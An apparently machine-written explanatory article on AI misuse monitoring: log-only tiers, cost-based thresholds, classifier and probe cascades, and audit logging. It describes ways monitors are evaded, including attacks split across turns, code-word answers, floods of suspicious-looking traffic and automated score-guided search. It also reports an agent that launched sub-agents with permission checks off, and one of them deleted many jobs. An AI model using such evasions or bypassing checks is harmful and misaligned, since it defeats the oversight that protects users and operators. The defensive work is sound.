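# Logging borderline AI inputs without blocking them, and detecting misuse that no single message reveals

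## What it means to log a message without blocking it

Companies that offer AI systems to the public check traffic for misuse such as fraud, spam and malware writing. In the simplest kind of check, the service either answers a message or blocks it and says it will not help. Some services have a third option for doubtful cases, which is to answer as usual but record the exchange for a person or a stronger AI model to review later. The cases handled this way make up the log-only tier.

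The arrangement needs two pieces of software, the model that answers the user and a monitor that reads the traffic and gives it a suspicion score. The monitor may be a classifier (a program trained to sort text into categories) or a second language model. The operator decides which scores lead to which outcome.

### One doubtful message, from score to review

Suppose a user asks a general-purpose assistant how to silence a certain make of burglar alarm without the keypad code. The user may have just moved into a house with that alarm, or may be planning to break into one. The monitor scores the message 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 1. The operator has set a log threshold of 0.4, above which the service records a message, and a block threshold of 0.9, above which it blocks the message.

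A score of 0.55 falls between the logging and blocking thresholds, so the monitor logs the exchange without stopping it, and the user sees nothing unusual. The model may still refuse to answer, because developers train models to turn down some requests.

The service then writes a record that links the monitor's finding to the message. Cloudflare, a network company, does this in its AI Gateway, a relay between applications and the models they call. Liao explains in *Keep AI interactions secure and risk-free with Guardrails in AI Gateway* that each safety check carries the event ID of the original request, so a developer can match the two in the log.

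The last step is review, which may not involve a person. For the OpenAI models it hosts on Azure, Microsoft scores potential abuse by combining the classifier's findings with the customer's pattern of use. A sample of the flagged prompts and answers may then go to an automated review. Employees read them only when the automated review is unavailable or its result is too uncertain. If the review confirms enough abuse, Microsoft emails the customer, who typically gets a chance to explain or fix the problem unless the abuse is severe or recurring.

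If the monitor had returned 0.1, the model would have answered in the same way and nobody would have had a reason to look back, but a copy of the exchange might still exist. Under Google's *Abuse monitoring* policy for the Gemini API, which developers' software uses to call Google's models, Google keeps prompts, context and outputs for 55 days, and authorised employees may assess the ones that filters flag. For some models on Google's cloud platform, detection comes before logging. Under Google Cloud's *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"*, Google may log a customer's prompts once its classifiers detect suspicious activity that needs investigation. Storage alone is therefore a poor sign of a log-only tier, which exists where a monitor has selected an exchange for later review.

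At 0.95 the service would have stopped the message. Liao's example is a user who asks how to steal company data without detection. The gateway returns a short notice and never forwards the request to the model, which also saves the cost of processing it. The log records blocked prompts too, so the practical difference between blocking a message and only logging it is whether the model answers.

That difference cuts both ways. If the alarm question came from a burglar, he has his instructions and no review will take them back. A reviewer can act only on what comes next: later requests, the account, the rule that let the question through. In return, the new homeowner gets help, and a person probing for the limits gets no refusal to learn from. (A service can also steer the reply instead of stopping it, as the AI developer Anthropic describes in Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025).)

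A monitor that only logs messages also has more time. It can run while the conversation continues or hours later, whereas a monitor that blocks must be fast enough to act before the answer reaches the user. Analysis done after the answer has been sent is called offline monitoring.

### Two kinds of borderline case

In some borderline cases, it is unclear whether the rules forbid the text. For example, a policy may forbid glorifying violence, and a user may ask for song lyrics in the voice of a gang member. The message contains all the relevant information, but two careful reviewers may still disagree about whether the rule applies. The operator can resolve this by rewriting the rule, or by ruling on a few dozen such requests and adjusting the monitor to match.

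In other cases the rules plainly permit the text and only the purpose is in doubt. Anthropic met this problem in October 2024, when it gave its Claude models the ability to operate a computer. In *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues give the example of a user who asks Claude to click a button on a website. The user may be testing the site's interface or running a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with false clicks. Rewriting the rule does not help, because clicking buttons is what the tool is for. Nor does rereading the request, because it doesn't show how many clicks there were, on whose pages and over what period.

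An ambiguous text, such as a disputed song lyric, tends to receive a middling score from a monitor, which puts it in the log. A request to click a button rightly receives a low score for its wording, so it falls below the log threshold even when it comes from a click farm. An operator who logs only messages with middling scores will therefore miss almost all click farms while collecting many disputed lyrics.

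Sumers and colleagues attribute the gap to classifiers that judge one interaction at a time. These classifiers reduce each interaction to a number, which makes it hard to detect a pattern that is harmful only in aggregate. They also cover only the harms their developers anticipated. The researchers' own system uses a language model to summarise each interaction and then summarise the summaries. The model is instructed to flag overtly harmful use even outside the listed categories. The system flagged attempts to buy precursors and components for explosives, which its specification did not explicitly cover. This is a single instance reported by the system's developers, but it illustrates why they use summaries in addition to classifiers.

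Many real messages are partly of both kinds. For example, it is unclear whether a rule against helping with burglary covers the alarm question, and the answer depends partly on who is asking.

### Four scopes of evidence

An operator can look for evidence in a single message, in a whole conversation, in an account's history, or across many accounts. The button shows what each wider view adds.

The single message contains a request to click, and nothing in it justifies flagging it. Checking one message by itself is enough when the text alone breaks a rule, as with the question about stealing company data.

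In the conversation, the agent (a model that acts on a computer or calls other software) clicks an advertisement, clears the browser's cookies, reloads the page and clicks again. This sequence raises suspicion, although people who test websites also clear cookies. The conversation is also the narrowest scope that can show boundary-testing, in which a user makes repeated requests to approach a forbidden aim step by step or to find where refusals begin.

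In the account's history, the same routine has run every night for three weeks on the pages of forty unrelated companies, which no plausible tester would do. Account histories are useful for detecting this kind of frequency and persistence. Microsoft's abuse score rises with the volume and severity of harmful content and with signs of intent, such as recurring jailbreak attempts (prompts written to get a model past its restrictions). Anthropic compares signs of abuse, such as unusual spikes in an account's activity, with typical patterns of use.

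A careful fraudster would spread the clicks over fifty accounts so that each shows only a modest number. No single account's history would look strange, and the fraud would be visible only in what the accounts have in common, such as clicks on the same pages at the same hours. Anthropic's paper on its traffic-analysis tool, *Clio: Privacy-Preserving Insights into Real-World AI Use*, includes a case study of coordinated misuse that is invisible in any single conversation.

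Evidence at the wider scopes accumulates slowly. The click farm's three-week pattern doesn't exist on the first night, so no monitor could have used it to block the first click. The operator can find the pattern later only if earlier exchanges, or summaries of them, are still on file. This is the strongest practical reason for recording traffic that looks harmless when it arrives. Recording it is also where the intrusion on ordinary users begins, because the same files hold their conversations.

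### Counting hits and errors

A score can express either how confident the monitor is that a message belongs to a harmful category or how severe the harm would be. Some products report both. A threshold turns either kind of score into a yes or no, and the results fall into four groups. The counts below are invented and assume a monitor that has read 100,000 messages.

| | Truly harmful | Truly harmless | Total |
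|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 999 | 1,079 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 98,901 | 98,921 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

- **Base rate:** the share of all traffic that is truly harmful, here 100 of 100,000, or 0.1%.
- **Recall:** the share of harmful cases that the monitor flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%.
- **False-positive rate:** the share of harmless cases that the monitor flags, here 999 of 99,900, or 1%.
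- **Precision:** the share of flagged cases that are truly harmful, here 80 of 1,079, or about 7.4%.

If about one message in a thousand is harmful, a monitor that catches 80% of harmful messages and wrongly flags only 1% of harmless ones will still be wrong about roughly thirteen of every fourteen messages it flags. This is because harmful messages are so rare. If 10% of messages were harmful, about 90% of those flagged by the same monitor would be harmful.

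The effect of the low precision depends on what happens to flagged messages. Blocking them stops 80 harmful messages but leaves 999 harmless ones unanswered. If they are only logged, the 999 harmless messages are answered, but reviewers have 1,079 records to read, and the people who wrote the messages lose some privacy.

All four measures also depend on whether one counts messages, conversations or accounts, so a figure for recall or false positives means little without that unit. A reviewer may notice a person who sends ten harmful messages after only one is flagged, so recall can be higher by account than by message. False positives also accumulate across an account. If 1% of harmless messages were flagged at random, an innocent user who sent 100 messages would have about a 63% chance of at least one flag.

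### The precedent in network security

Operators of computer networks faced the choice between recording and blocking two decades ago. Intrusion detection software monitors events on a network or computer for signs of an attack. Intrusion prevention software can do all of this and also try to stop the incident, according to Radack's *Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems* (2007). Radack's bulletin came from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which in February 2007 had replaced its *Intrusion Detection Systems (IDS)* (2001) with a guide that also covered prevention, Scarfone and Mell's *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)* (2007).

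TaoSecurity's *Comment on Draft NIST Publications* (2006), a security blog post, criticized the merger because the draft guide seemed to treat detection and prevention as equivalent functions. It argued that vendors had sold prevention products as the cure for false positives while applying the same inspection logic as before. If the logic is the same, it produces the same false positives, and one that once took a few minutes of an analyst's time now cuts off a legitimate connection.

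Network Computing's *NIP Attacks in the Bud* tested two intrusion-prevention products on a live network. At first they produced numerous false positives, some apparently caused by an ordinary instant-messaging program on a Mac. Tuning reduced the number considerably. The testers were convinced that both products would block known malicious traffic, but they had to choose carefully which alerts would trigger blocking, and they doubted that the products were accurate enough at spotting unknown attacks.

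Manufacturers dealt with this problem by letting customers choose. Administrators could usually turn prevention on or off for each type of alert, according to Radack. Some sensors also have a simulation mode, which turns off all blocking and shows where the sensor would have blocked something.

Intrusion detection also parallels the monitoring of AI services in that what a detector can catch depends on how much evidence it examines at once. The simplest intrusion detectors compare one packet or log entry at a time with a list of known attacks and keep no memory of earlier ones, so they miss attacks made up of several innocuous events. The parallel is weaker when it comes to judging purpose, because software can recognise a known attack by its form, but a click made for a tester looks exactly like one made for a fraudster.

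### What current products offer

The gateways and filters that companies sell to developers of AI applications also have this switch. Cloudflare's *Usage considerations* lists Flag, Ignore and Block as settings for each category of hazard, separately for prompts and responses, and a flagged prompt still goes to the model. Google Cloud's *Configure floor settings* lists the options "Inspect only" and "Inspect and block violations" for Model Armor, Google's filter. Microsoft names its two actions "Annotate" and "Annotate and block". AWS, Amazon's cloud division, has a detect mode that takes no action and returns the finding in a trace, a technical report attached to the response.

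AWS presents that mode mainly as a way to test a guardrail before it blocks anything. In AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, the developer uses it to look for false positives without affecting customers, then switches to blocking once the results are satisfactory. A log-only tier keeps that mode on permanently for one band of scores. A newer AWS interface suits this better. It only detects, and the developer sets the thresholds and decides whether to block, pass, retry or log, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces a new API targeting agentic AI workflows* (June 2026). Each check returns a score between 0 and 1, according to AWS's *Use the InvokeGuardrailChecks API in your application*.

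None of these settings provides a log-only tier without further work. In Model Armor, logging is a separate switch, and a developer who chooses "Inspect only" without turning logging on cannot review the prompts and responses later. Microsoft returns the category, the severity and whether the filter acted, and AWS returns its trace, but the application has to store these findings if anyone is to review them. The settings also govern checks on individual prompts, responses or steps, so detecting patterns in an account's activity is left to whoever keeps its history. Often both the application's developer and the model provider, which has its own abuse monitoring, keep one.

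The names of the settings can be misleading. High strength in AWS's filters blocks content even when the monitor's confidence is low, whereas Microsoft's high setting flags only the most severe content. Microsoft's documentation is also inconsistent. Its guardrail overview labels the low setting "least restrictive", although that setting flags the most content, while its page on content filters describes filtering from low severity upwards as the strictest configuration. An operator who copies a setting by name from one product to another may get the opposite of what they intended, so they should test it with sample messages first.

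Access to the non-blocking option also varies. Microsoft requires customers to get approval before they switch the content filters for Azure OpenAI models to annotation alone. It does not offer annotation without blocking for agents, whose guardrails are still in preview. The button-click problem arises with agents, and AWS designed its detect-only interface for them.

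## Choosing what to allow, log and block

The thresholds in the burglar-alarm example, 0.4 for logging and 0.9 for blocking, were arbitrary. An operator can derive real ones from how bad each kind of mistake is.

### Deriving the thresholds from costs

Take one doubtful message and let p be the probability that it is harmful. If it is harmful and the service answers it, the harm costs H. If it is harmless and the service blocks it, the lost help and the annoyed customer cost B. Reviewing a logged message costs R, which should cover the intrusion on the user as well as the reviewer's time. Because review comes after the answer, it can prevent only a share d of the harm, for instance by closing the account before its owner does more. The expected costs of the three options are:

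- **Allow:** pH
- **Log and review:** R + p(1 − d)H
- **Block:** (1 − p)B

Logging has a lower expected loss than allowing when p is above the log threshold, R/(dH), and a lower expected loss than blocking when p is below the block threshold, (B − R)/(B + (1 − d)H).

Suppose a review costs 5, a wrongful block costs 20 and the harm costs 1,000, in dollars or any other unit. The thresholds then depend on how much of the harm a review can still prevent.

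| Share of harm that review can prevent (d) | Allow | Log | Block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | below 0.6% | 0.6% to 12.5% | above 12.5% |
| 0.5 | below 1% | 1% to 2.9% | above 2.9% |
| 0 | below 2% | never | above 2% |

In the last row the harm is irreversible. Review costs money and prevents nothing, so the operator should either allow or block, switching from allowing to blocking at B/(B + H), or about 2%. With these costs, logging becomes worthwhile for some inputs once review can prevent about 26% of the harm. The general condition is d > R(B + H)/(BH), which is close to R/B when the harm is much larger than the cost of a wrongful block. An operator can use this approximation without putting a price on the harm. If a review costs a quarter as much as a wrongful block, it has to prevent at least a quarter of the harm.

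The click farm from the previous section would pass easily because it runs every night for weeks, so an operator who finds it on the third night can prevent most of the fraud. Instructions for making a poison are different because the user has all of them as soon as the answer arrives. Most cases lie between these two. It is easy to overestimate d because several things have to go right. If reviewers recognise 80% of harmful cases, and closing the account then stops 60% of the damage, d is only 0.48.

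Very severe harm lowers both thresholds. With H at 1,000,000 and d at 0.5, the log range runs from 0.001% to 0.003%, so the operator would block almost any input that seemed even slightly suspicious.

Decision theorists call this arrangement three-way decision-making. *CATWAY* (2026), a paper on robots that can act, ask or refuse, describes Yao's version, which gives each of three actions one loss if a hypothesis is true and another if it is false, and calculates two thresholds from those losses. The *Handbook of Rough Set Extensions and Uncertainty Models* (2026) applies it to a bank that rejects applicants whose probability of being safe is 28.6% or less, approves those above about 94.7% and manually reviews the rest. The log threshold is also a standard rule on its own. In *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026), a case goes to review when the probability of a fault exceeds the cost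 of review divided by the loss it prevents.

*CATWAY* points out that the probability estimate stays separate from the costs. An operator who stores each message's probability can therefore change B or H later and immediately see which messages would have moved between tiers, without retraining the monitor.

The model leaves out what an operator learns from the log. Reviewing a disputed song lyric may prevent no harm, but the ruling helps the operator adjust the monitor, and that benefit should be subtracted from R. Learning is also a reason to review a random sample. In the formulas above, expected cost changes linearly with the share of cases reviewed, so it is always lowest when the operator reviews either all the cases at a given probability or none of them.

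The model also treats each message as a separate decision and doesn't account for evidence that accumulates across messages. Catching a pattern like the click farm's therefore requires a threshold on the accumulated score.

### Turning scores into probabilities

The thresholds in the table are far below 0.4 and 0.9 because they are probabilities, and a monitor's score usually is not. Developers often train and tune monitors on data in which harmful examples are common. *Escalate or Close* (Kisielewicz, Kędziora and Nguyen, 2026) adjusts the scores of monitors that screen web requests as if half of all requests were attacks. If only one request in a thousand is an attack, a score of 0.9 on that scale corresponds to a probability of about 0.9%. In the cost example with d at 0.5, a message with that probability would not even be logged.

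Before using cost thresholds, an operator has to calibrate the monitor so that about 2% of the messages it rates at 2% are actually harmful. This requires labelled examples from live traffic, and calibrating ratings near 1% requires many of them.

*Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) reports this difficulty with a model that predicts whether the Columbia River will be too warm for salmon. The researchers set the cost of a missed warm day at 100, a false alarm at 3 and an expert's review at 1. With a perfect reviewer, an expert should check a prediction of safe water whenever its chance of being wrong exceeds 1%. The researchers trained a separate estimator on six signals to find the model's mistakes. It ranked them slightly better than the model's own confidence did, but decisions based on it cost 0.567 a day, against 0.416 for decisions based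 on confidence. The estimator had only 1,195 training examples from which to learn to recognise a 1% risk, and it sent 44% of days to review instead of 31%. The costs were illustrative and the task was far from content moderation, but a misuse monitor has to be accurate in the same low range of probabilities, with much rarer positives.

An operator who can't calibrate that finely can set the log threshold by capacity instead. Kisielewicz and colleagues do this with a "benign budget", the share of harmless traffic that the operator decides the next stage can handle. If the budget is 1%, the operator sets the threshold so that 1% of a harmless sample scores above it. This method depends only on the order of the scores.

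Yu and colleagues prove that if the number of reviews is fixed, the best policy is to review the cases with the largest expected saving, pdH − R in the notation above. These can be quite different from the cases most likely to be harmful. A 30% chance of spam may deserve less attention than a 1% chance of planned violence. Each further review saves less than the one before, so an operator can stop hiring reviewers when the next one would cost more than they would save.

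### Staffing a day's queue

Suppose a service handles 1,000,000 conversations a day, of which 100 are harmful. Its monitor has 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, so it flags 90 harmful conversations and 9,999 harmless ones. Reading all 10,089 at five minutes each would take 841 hours, which is a day's work for about 105 people on eight-hour shifts. Fewer than 1% of the conversations they read would be harmful.

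The usual remedy is a cascade, in which a cheap monitor checks everything and passes suspicious cases to a more expensive one. Say the second monitor flags 80% of the harmful conversations it receives and 2% of the harmless ones. That leaves 272 conversations for people to read, which takes three reviewers instead of 105. The last row of the table shows the result if the second monitor flags 20% of the harmless conversations instead.

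| Arrangement | Conversations to review | Truly harmful | Precision | Hours a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First monitor only | 10,089 | 90 | 0.9% | 841 |
| Second monitor keeps 2% of the harmless | 272 | 72 | 26% | 23 |
| Second monitor keeps 20% of the harmless | 2,072 | 72 | 3.5% | 173 |

The second monitor also discards 18 harmful conversations that the first had caught, so overall recall falls from 90% to 72%. The operator must pay for 10,089 calls to the larger model every day, though each call costs far less than five minutes of a person's time.

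After the first monitor, the average flagged conversation has a 0.9% chance of being harmful, just under the 1% at which human review becomes worthwhile in the cost example when d is 0.5. After the second monitor, the chance is 26%, above the block threshold in every row of the earlier table. If the second monitor works fast enough to hold back the answer, the operator in the example should block these conversations rather than just log them.

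Logging them still makes sense in two situations. The first is when the second monitor runs offline, so the answer has already gone out and the operator only has to decide whether to spend the five minutes. The second is when wrongful blocks cost a lot. If cutting off a harmless user costs 500 instead of 20, perhaps because the user runs a business on the service, the block threshold rises from 2.9% to 49.5%, and a 26% case should be logged instead of blocked.

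### When both stages make the same mistakes

The 2% is the easiest figure in the staffing example to get wrong. An operator might measure it by running the second monitor on ordinary traffic, but in the cascade that monitor receives only what the first has flagged. The harmless conversations it receives are chemistry homework, crime novels and security audits that the first monitor has wrongly flagged. If the second monitor flags them too, the operator needs 22 reviewers instead of three, as the table's last row shows.

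Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Security*, explain the effect with likelihood ratios. A monitor's likelihood ratio is its recall divided by its false-positive rate, and each stage multiplies the odds that a flagged case is harmful by its ratio. In the staffing example, the odds start at 1 to 9,999. The first monitor multiplies them by 0.9/0.01, or 90, and the second by 0.8/0.02, or 40. The resulting odds of about 0.36 to 1 correspond to the precision of 26%. When the second monitor flags 20% of the harmless cases it receives, its ratio drops from 40 to 4. If it repeated every mistake of the first, its ratio would be 1 and the odds would not change.

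The algebra doesn't show how much real monitors' errors overlap, which has to be measured. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that language models tend to make the same mistakes, especially when they come from the same developer or share a base architecture. More accurate models also share more mistakes, so a stronger second stage may not solve the problem.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested cascades for grading answers against a rubric, in which a cheap judge sends its less confident verdicts to a fallback judge. The errors both judges made were most common among the cheap judge's most confident verdicts. A cascade never sends those verdicts on, and doing so would not have helped much because the fallback made the same mistakes.

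*Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (2026) found the opposite when five models searched computer records for traces of an intrusion. Of their 37 distinct false positives, 36 came from a single model each and one came from two models. False positives are less likely to overlap on that task, because a model can wrongly flag any of many files or processes, whereas a monitor judging a conversation can only wrongly flag that conversation. Still, the contrast is a good reason for operators to measure overlap on their own task. They can collect harmless cases that the first monitor flagged and count how many the second also flags.

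If the overlap is large, Noumi and colleagues advise making the second stage meaningfully different, such as by using a model from another provider, a different kind of evidence or a fixed rule. They do not consider giving the same model a second prompt different enough.

### Anthropic's cascade for weapons-related requests

Anthropic uses a cascade to stop its models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how it developed. The monitors are mostly language models that Anthropic fine-tunes on synthetic examples, using written rules about what they should catch. They block instead of logging, as one would expect for harm this severe, but a log-only tier can use the same kind of cascade.

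The previous system used one classifier for the user's prompt and another that saw only the reply. Testers recruited by Anthropic evaded it by scattering a forbidden question through harmless text, or by having the model answer in code words that made no sense without the prompt. Anthropic then built an exchange classifier, which reads the reply together with the prompt. Testers found two serious weaknesses in it in 226,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the older system, though a rate estimated from two cases is uncertain. The new classifier also needed 50% more computing power.

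To reduce compute, the developers put a smaller classifier in front. It uses about a third as much compute, screens every exchange and passes on roughly 10%. Flagged exchanges go to a better classifier instead of being refused immediately, so the first stage can tolerate many false positives, and the developers set its threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of known attacks. Total compute fell by a factor of 5.4. The updated second-stage classifier alone accounts for a factor of 3, so the cascade and any other changes account for the remaining factor of about 1.8.

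The first stage, a small classifier that read everything, made up about 77% of the remaining compute, so the developers replaced it with a linear probe. As a language model processes text, it computes a large set of internal numbers for every token (a word or part of a word). A probe takes a weighted sum of those numbers and turns it into a suspicion score. Since the model computes the numbers anyway, the probe adds almost no compute. In the researchers' illustration, it needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion.

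In the final design, the probe scores every exchange and escalates about 5.5% of them to the classifier. The system then combines the probe's and classifier's scores with nearly equal weight. This works partly because the two stages use different evidence. On a collection of attack attempts, the probe's scores agreed less with a classifier's than two classifiers' scores did with each other, and pairing the probe with a classifier stopped more attacks than pairing two classifiers.

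| System | Computing cost relative to previous generation | Serious weaknesses per 1,000 test queries | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then large | 27.8% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The final design's refusal rate of 0.05% comes from a month-long shadow deployment, in which a system scores live traffic without acting on it. Cunningham and colleagues compare it with the 0.38% published for the original system in 2025, but the previous generation in their own table refused only 0.073%. The final design also refuses slightly more than the cascade without a probe. Its clearest gain is in compute, since it uses about 40 times less than the exchange classifier alone and 8 times less than the earlier cascade. The refusal rate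 includes correct refusals, but with so little harmful traffic it should be close to the false-positive rate.

At these rates, a million exchanges would produce about 55,000 escalations and 500 refusals. The probe flagged the other 54,500, but their combined scores were too low for a refusal. They are obvious candidates for logging, but there are too many for people to read, since reviewing each for five minutes would take more than 4,500 hours. An operator adding a log-only tier to this design would need a separate log threshold on the combined score.

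### Google's cascade for cyberattack requests

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind design that uses a probe to detect prompts asking for help with cyberattacks. The system treats a prompt as harmless if the probe's score is below a lower threshold and as harmful if the score is above an upper threshold. It sends only the prompts in between to a full language model for a verdict. This is the same structure as allow, log and block, with the language model in place of the review queue.

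Sending about 8% of prompts to the language model gave a lower error than either the probe or the language model alone. The researchers also report that a cascade with Gemini 2.5 Flash did better than Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost. These two figures may describe different settings, since sending 8% of equally long prompts would cost about a twelfth as much as sending them all. The error bars are wide and overlap for many of the settings, so the saving is much better established than the gain in accuracy.

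The results for the separate components show where each one fails.

| Test set | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Selected probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompts wrongly flagged | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.7% |
| Harmless security questions wrongly flagged | 14.1% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Attacks in short prompts missed | 8.6% | 16.0% | 8.6% |
| Attacks built up over several turns missed | 13.5% | 20.9% | 26.3% |
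| Attacks hidden in a narrative missed | 20.7% | 33.9% | 42.5% |

Flash wrongly flagged harmless questions about security nearly 50 times as often as it did ordinary prompts. A first stage passes on this sort of traffic to the second, so the jump from 2% to 20% in the staffing example is plausible. The probe missed about twice as many attacks as Flash did when they were built up over several turns or hidden in a narrative. If the probe is confident that one of these attacks is harmless, Flash never receives it.

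Google's researchers chose the thresholds behind these figures by giving a false alarm on ordinary traffic a weight of 50, a missed attack 5 and a false alarm on a harmless security question 2, because they wanted almost never to label an ordinary prompt malicious. These weights suit a monitor whose flags can lead to a refusal. A false alarm does less damage in a log-only tier, so an operator who copied the thresholds there would probably log too little.

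Kramár and colleagues tested only prompts, not replies, and only one kind of misuse. Their findings informed the probes that Google now runs on Gemini, but the error rates come from test sets, not live traffic.

### Unfamiliar cases that never reach the second stage

A cascade can catch only what its first stage passes on. A first stage trained on known examples may give a new kind of misuse a low score, so that it never reaches the more capable second stage. Kisielewicz and colleagues measured this loss in two-tier screening of web requests. They did not test chat, so their percentages should not be applied to conversations, but the experiment's design suits any cascade.

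The researchers took seven families of web attack and left out one at a time when training the detectors and setting their thresholds. One family was path traversal, in which a request tries to reach files outside the folder that a website is meant to serve. ModernBERT, a small language model fine-tuned for the task, escalated 99.8% of these attacks when its training data included others like them. When the data did not, it escalated between 50% and 81% over ten training runs, with the same 5% allowance for escalating harmless traffic. Many of the misses were confident: in those runs, ModernBERT gave 37% to 60% of the unfamiliar attacks a score below 0.05, so flagging requests with middling scores would not have caught them.

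In a cascade, attacks that the first stage missed never reached the second. The second stage was Jev, a hosted model that returns a probability for a yes-or-no question. When Jev processed all the traffic itself, it escalated 99% of the path-traversal attacks. When ModernBERT ran first and passed on only the 20% of traffic it scored highest, the cascade escalated 79%. With a simpler first-stage detector that counts short strings of characters, the cascade escalated 19%.

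A public set of hand-written rules did better as a first stage, at 97%, because the researchers had not fitted it to the other attack families. But on exploits for recently published vulnerabilities, the cascade with these rules in front escalated only 73%, compared with 98% for Jev alone. Many of the exploits it missed looked like ordinary use of a website, such as a request to click a button.

An operator can run the same experiment by withholding one category of misuse from the first monitor's training data and checking how much of it still reaches the second monitor. Kisielewicz and colleagues recommend repeating the training several times, because runs with identical data gave such different results. Once the system is live, the operator can estimate what it misses by reviewing a random sample of unflagged traffic.

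A first stage can also fail by passing too much to the second. In the same study, one hosted model escalated 97% of harmless requests padded with meaningless text, enough for an attacker to flood the second stage. A log-only tier has the same weakness, since anyone who can write harmless messages that look suspicious can overwhelm the reviewers. Limiting how many cases one account can place in the queue would help, but an attacker could get around the limit by opening more accounts.

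### What a block reveals

The cost model penalizes a block only when the user is harmless. But a harmful user also learns from a block that the wording crossed the line, and someone testing the boundary can rephrase, try again and gradually learn where it is. Silent logging avoids most of this, but it means answering the request.

To include this in the formulas, let K be the extra harm that results when a block helps a harmful user work out what gets blocked. The expected loss from blocking becomes (1 − p)B + pK, and the block threshold rises to (B − R)/(B + (1 − d)H − K). In the example with d at 0.5, a K of 100 raises the threshold from 2.9% to 3.6%, and a K of 400 raises it to 12.5%. Secrecy therefore makes a large difference only if K is close to the harm that review cannot prevent, which is 500 in this example.

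It is hard to say how large K is in practice. Kisielewicz and colleagues ran an automated search that altered attacks and checked Jev's score after each change. Within 300 tries per attack, the search got past Jev with 43% of the attacks that Jev had originally escalated. But the score showed whether each change helped, which a plain refusal would not. Some of the successes were luck, because Jev's answers to the same request vary. When the researchers resubmitted the successful requests, Jev escalated them 60% of the time.

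Kramár and colleagues got a less worrying result with an automated attacker that received feedback on whether each attempt had succeeded. The attacker did not do significantly better than a simple method that wrote a single disguised prompt. Neither study compared a service that blocks with one that only logs.

Silent logging also hides less from testers than it seems to. The model behind the monitor still refuses some requests on its own, and testers learn something from those refusals. If the operator closes accounts soon after they appear in the log, testers with several accounts will eventually work out what triggered the closures.

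A service can also log the attempts it blocks. The testers who attacked Anthropic's final design made about 198,000 attempts over an estimated 1,736 hours and found one serious weakness. Anyone who probed a live service at that rate would leave a long record and get few useful answers. Logging without blocking is most useful at the start of a gradual approach, when the questions are still vague, the answers give away little, and the next few messages will show what the user is after.

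## Keeping a log that is complete, secure and lawful

An operator who answers a doubtful request and plans to judge it later needs a record that will still make sense weeks afterwards. Reviewers use these records to reconstruct individual cases, and auditors use thousands of them to check whether the monitor, the thresholds and the reviewers are working as intended.

### What each record should hold

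Suppose a reviewer opens the burglar-alarm question three weeks after the user asked it. The record should contain these fields.

| Field | What it is for |
|---|---|
| The message, or a pointer to it | The reviewer can judge the user's own words instead of relying on the score |
| The surrounding turns | They may show that the user had just moved house, or that the next question was about a neighbour's holidays |
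| The model's answer | It shows whether the user got instructions or a refusal, and so how much harm is left to prevent |
| The score from each monitor | It sets the case's place in the queue and lets an auditor check calibration |
| Versions of the monitor, thresholds and written policy | An auditor can repeat the decision under the rules of the day |
| Blocking and logging settings at the time | They show whether the service let the message through on purpose |
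| Request ID and time | They put events in order and let the operator match the log against traffic |
| Account identifier | It links the case to others from the same account |
| Later decisions | They show who reviewed the case, what they concluded and why, and whether anyone reversed it |

The version fields are easy to leave out because reviewers don't miss them at first. But if flags fall from 1,000 a day to 600, an auditor needs those fields to tell whether misuse declined or somebody raised a threshold.

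Storing a pointer avoids making a second copy of a sensitive conversation, but the pointer is useless once the original expires. If an operator kept traffic for 55 days, as Google does for the Gemini API, a reviewer who opened a case on day 60 would find the score but not the text. The service should therefore copy the text when the monitor flags it, or keep the original for longer. Anthropic keeps the text of an organisation's flagged chats for up to two years and the classification scores for up to seven. Once the text is deleted, an auditor could still count the flags but could not check whether they were right.

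The service can identify each account in the log by a code instead of a name, computed with a secret key, so that a reviewer sees which cases belong together without learning whose they are. But if the operator changes the key every month, nobody can link the cases in a campaign that runs from one month into the next.

The same record has to include later decisions, such as successful appeals. Between July and December 2025, Anthropic received about 52,000 appeals against account bans and overturned about 1,700. A log without those reversals would still list about 1,700 mistaken bans as confirmed misuse. Those entries would count against the users the next time they were flagged, and would mislead anyone who used them to calibrate a monitor.

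An auditor also needs to know which traffic the monitors read. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the company's risk report, lists the sampling rates for Anthropic's internal traffic. The offline monitors read one stream of agent output in full, 25% of the impactful tool calls from common coding agents, and 0.2% of other internal traffic that involves tools. If a monitor picks requests independently at 0.2%, it has an 18% chance of reading at least one request from an episode of 100, so an absence of flags is very weak evidence that the episode was harmless.

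The same post describes an incident involving an Anthropic employee whose AI use was not logged. The employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. The agent started sub-agents with permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic thinks the deletion was accidental and that the agent meant to remove only jobs it had started itself, but the company has no monitoring record to confirm this.

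### Eleven months without a log

Anthropic's human feedback platforms collect conversations and ratings from people who work for outside vendors. In May 2025 the company began deploying models with classifiers that block help with biological weapons, but the classifiers covered none of the traffic on these platforms until April 2026. Anthropic disclosed the gap in its Risk Report of 14 August 2026, and The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) gives the details.

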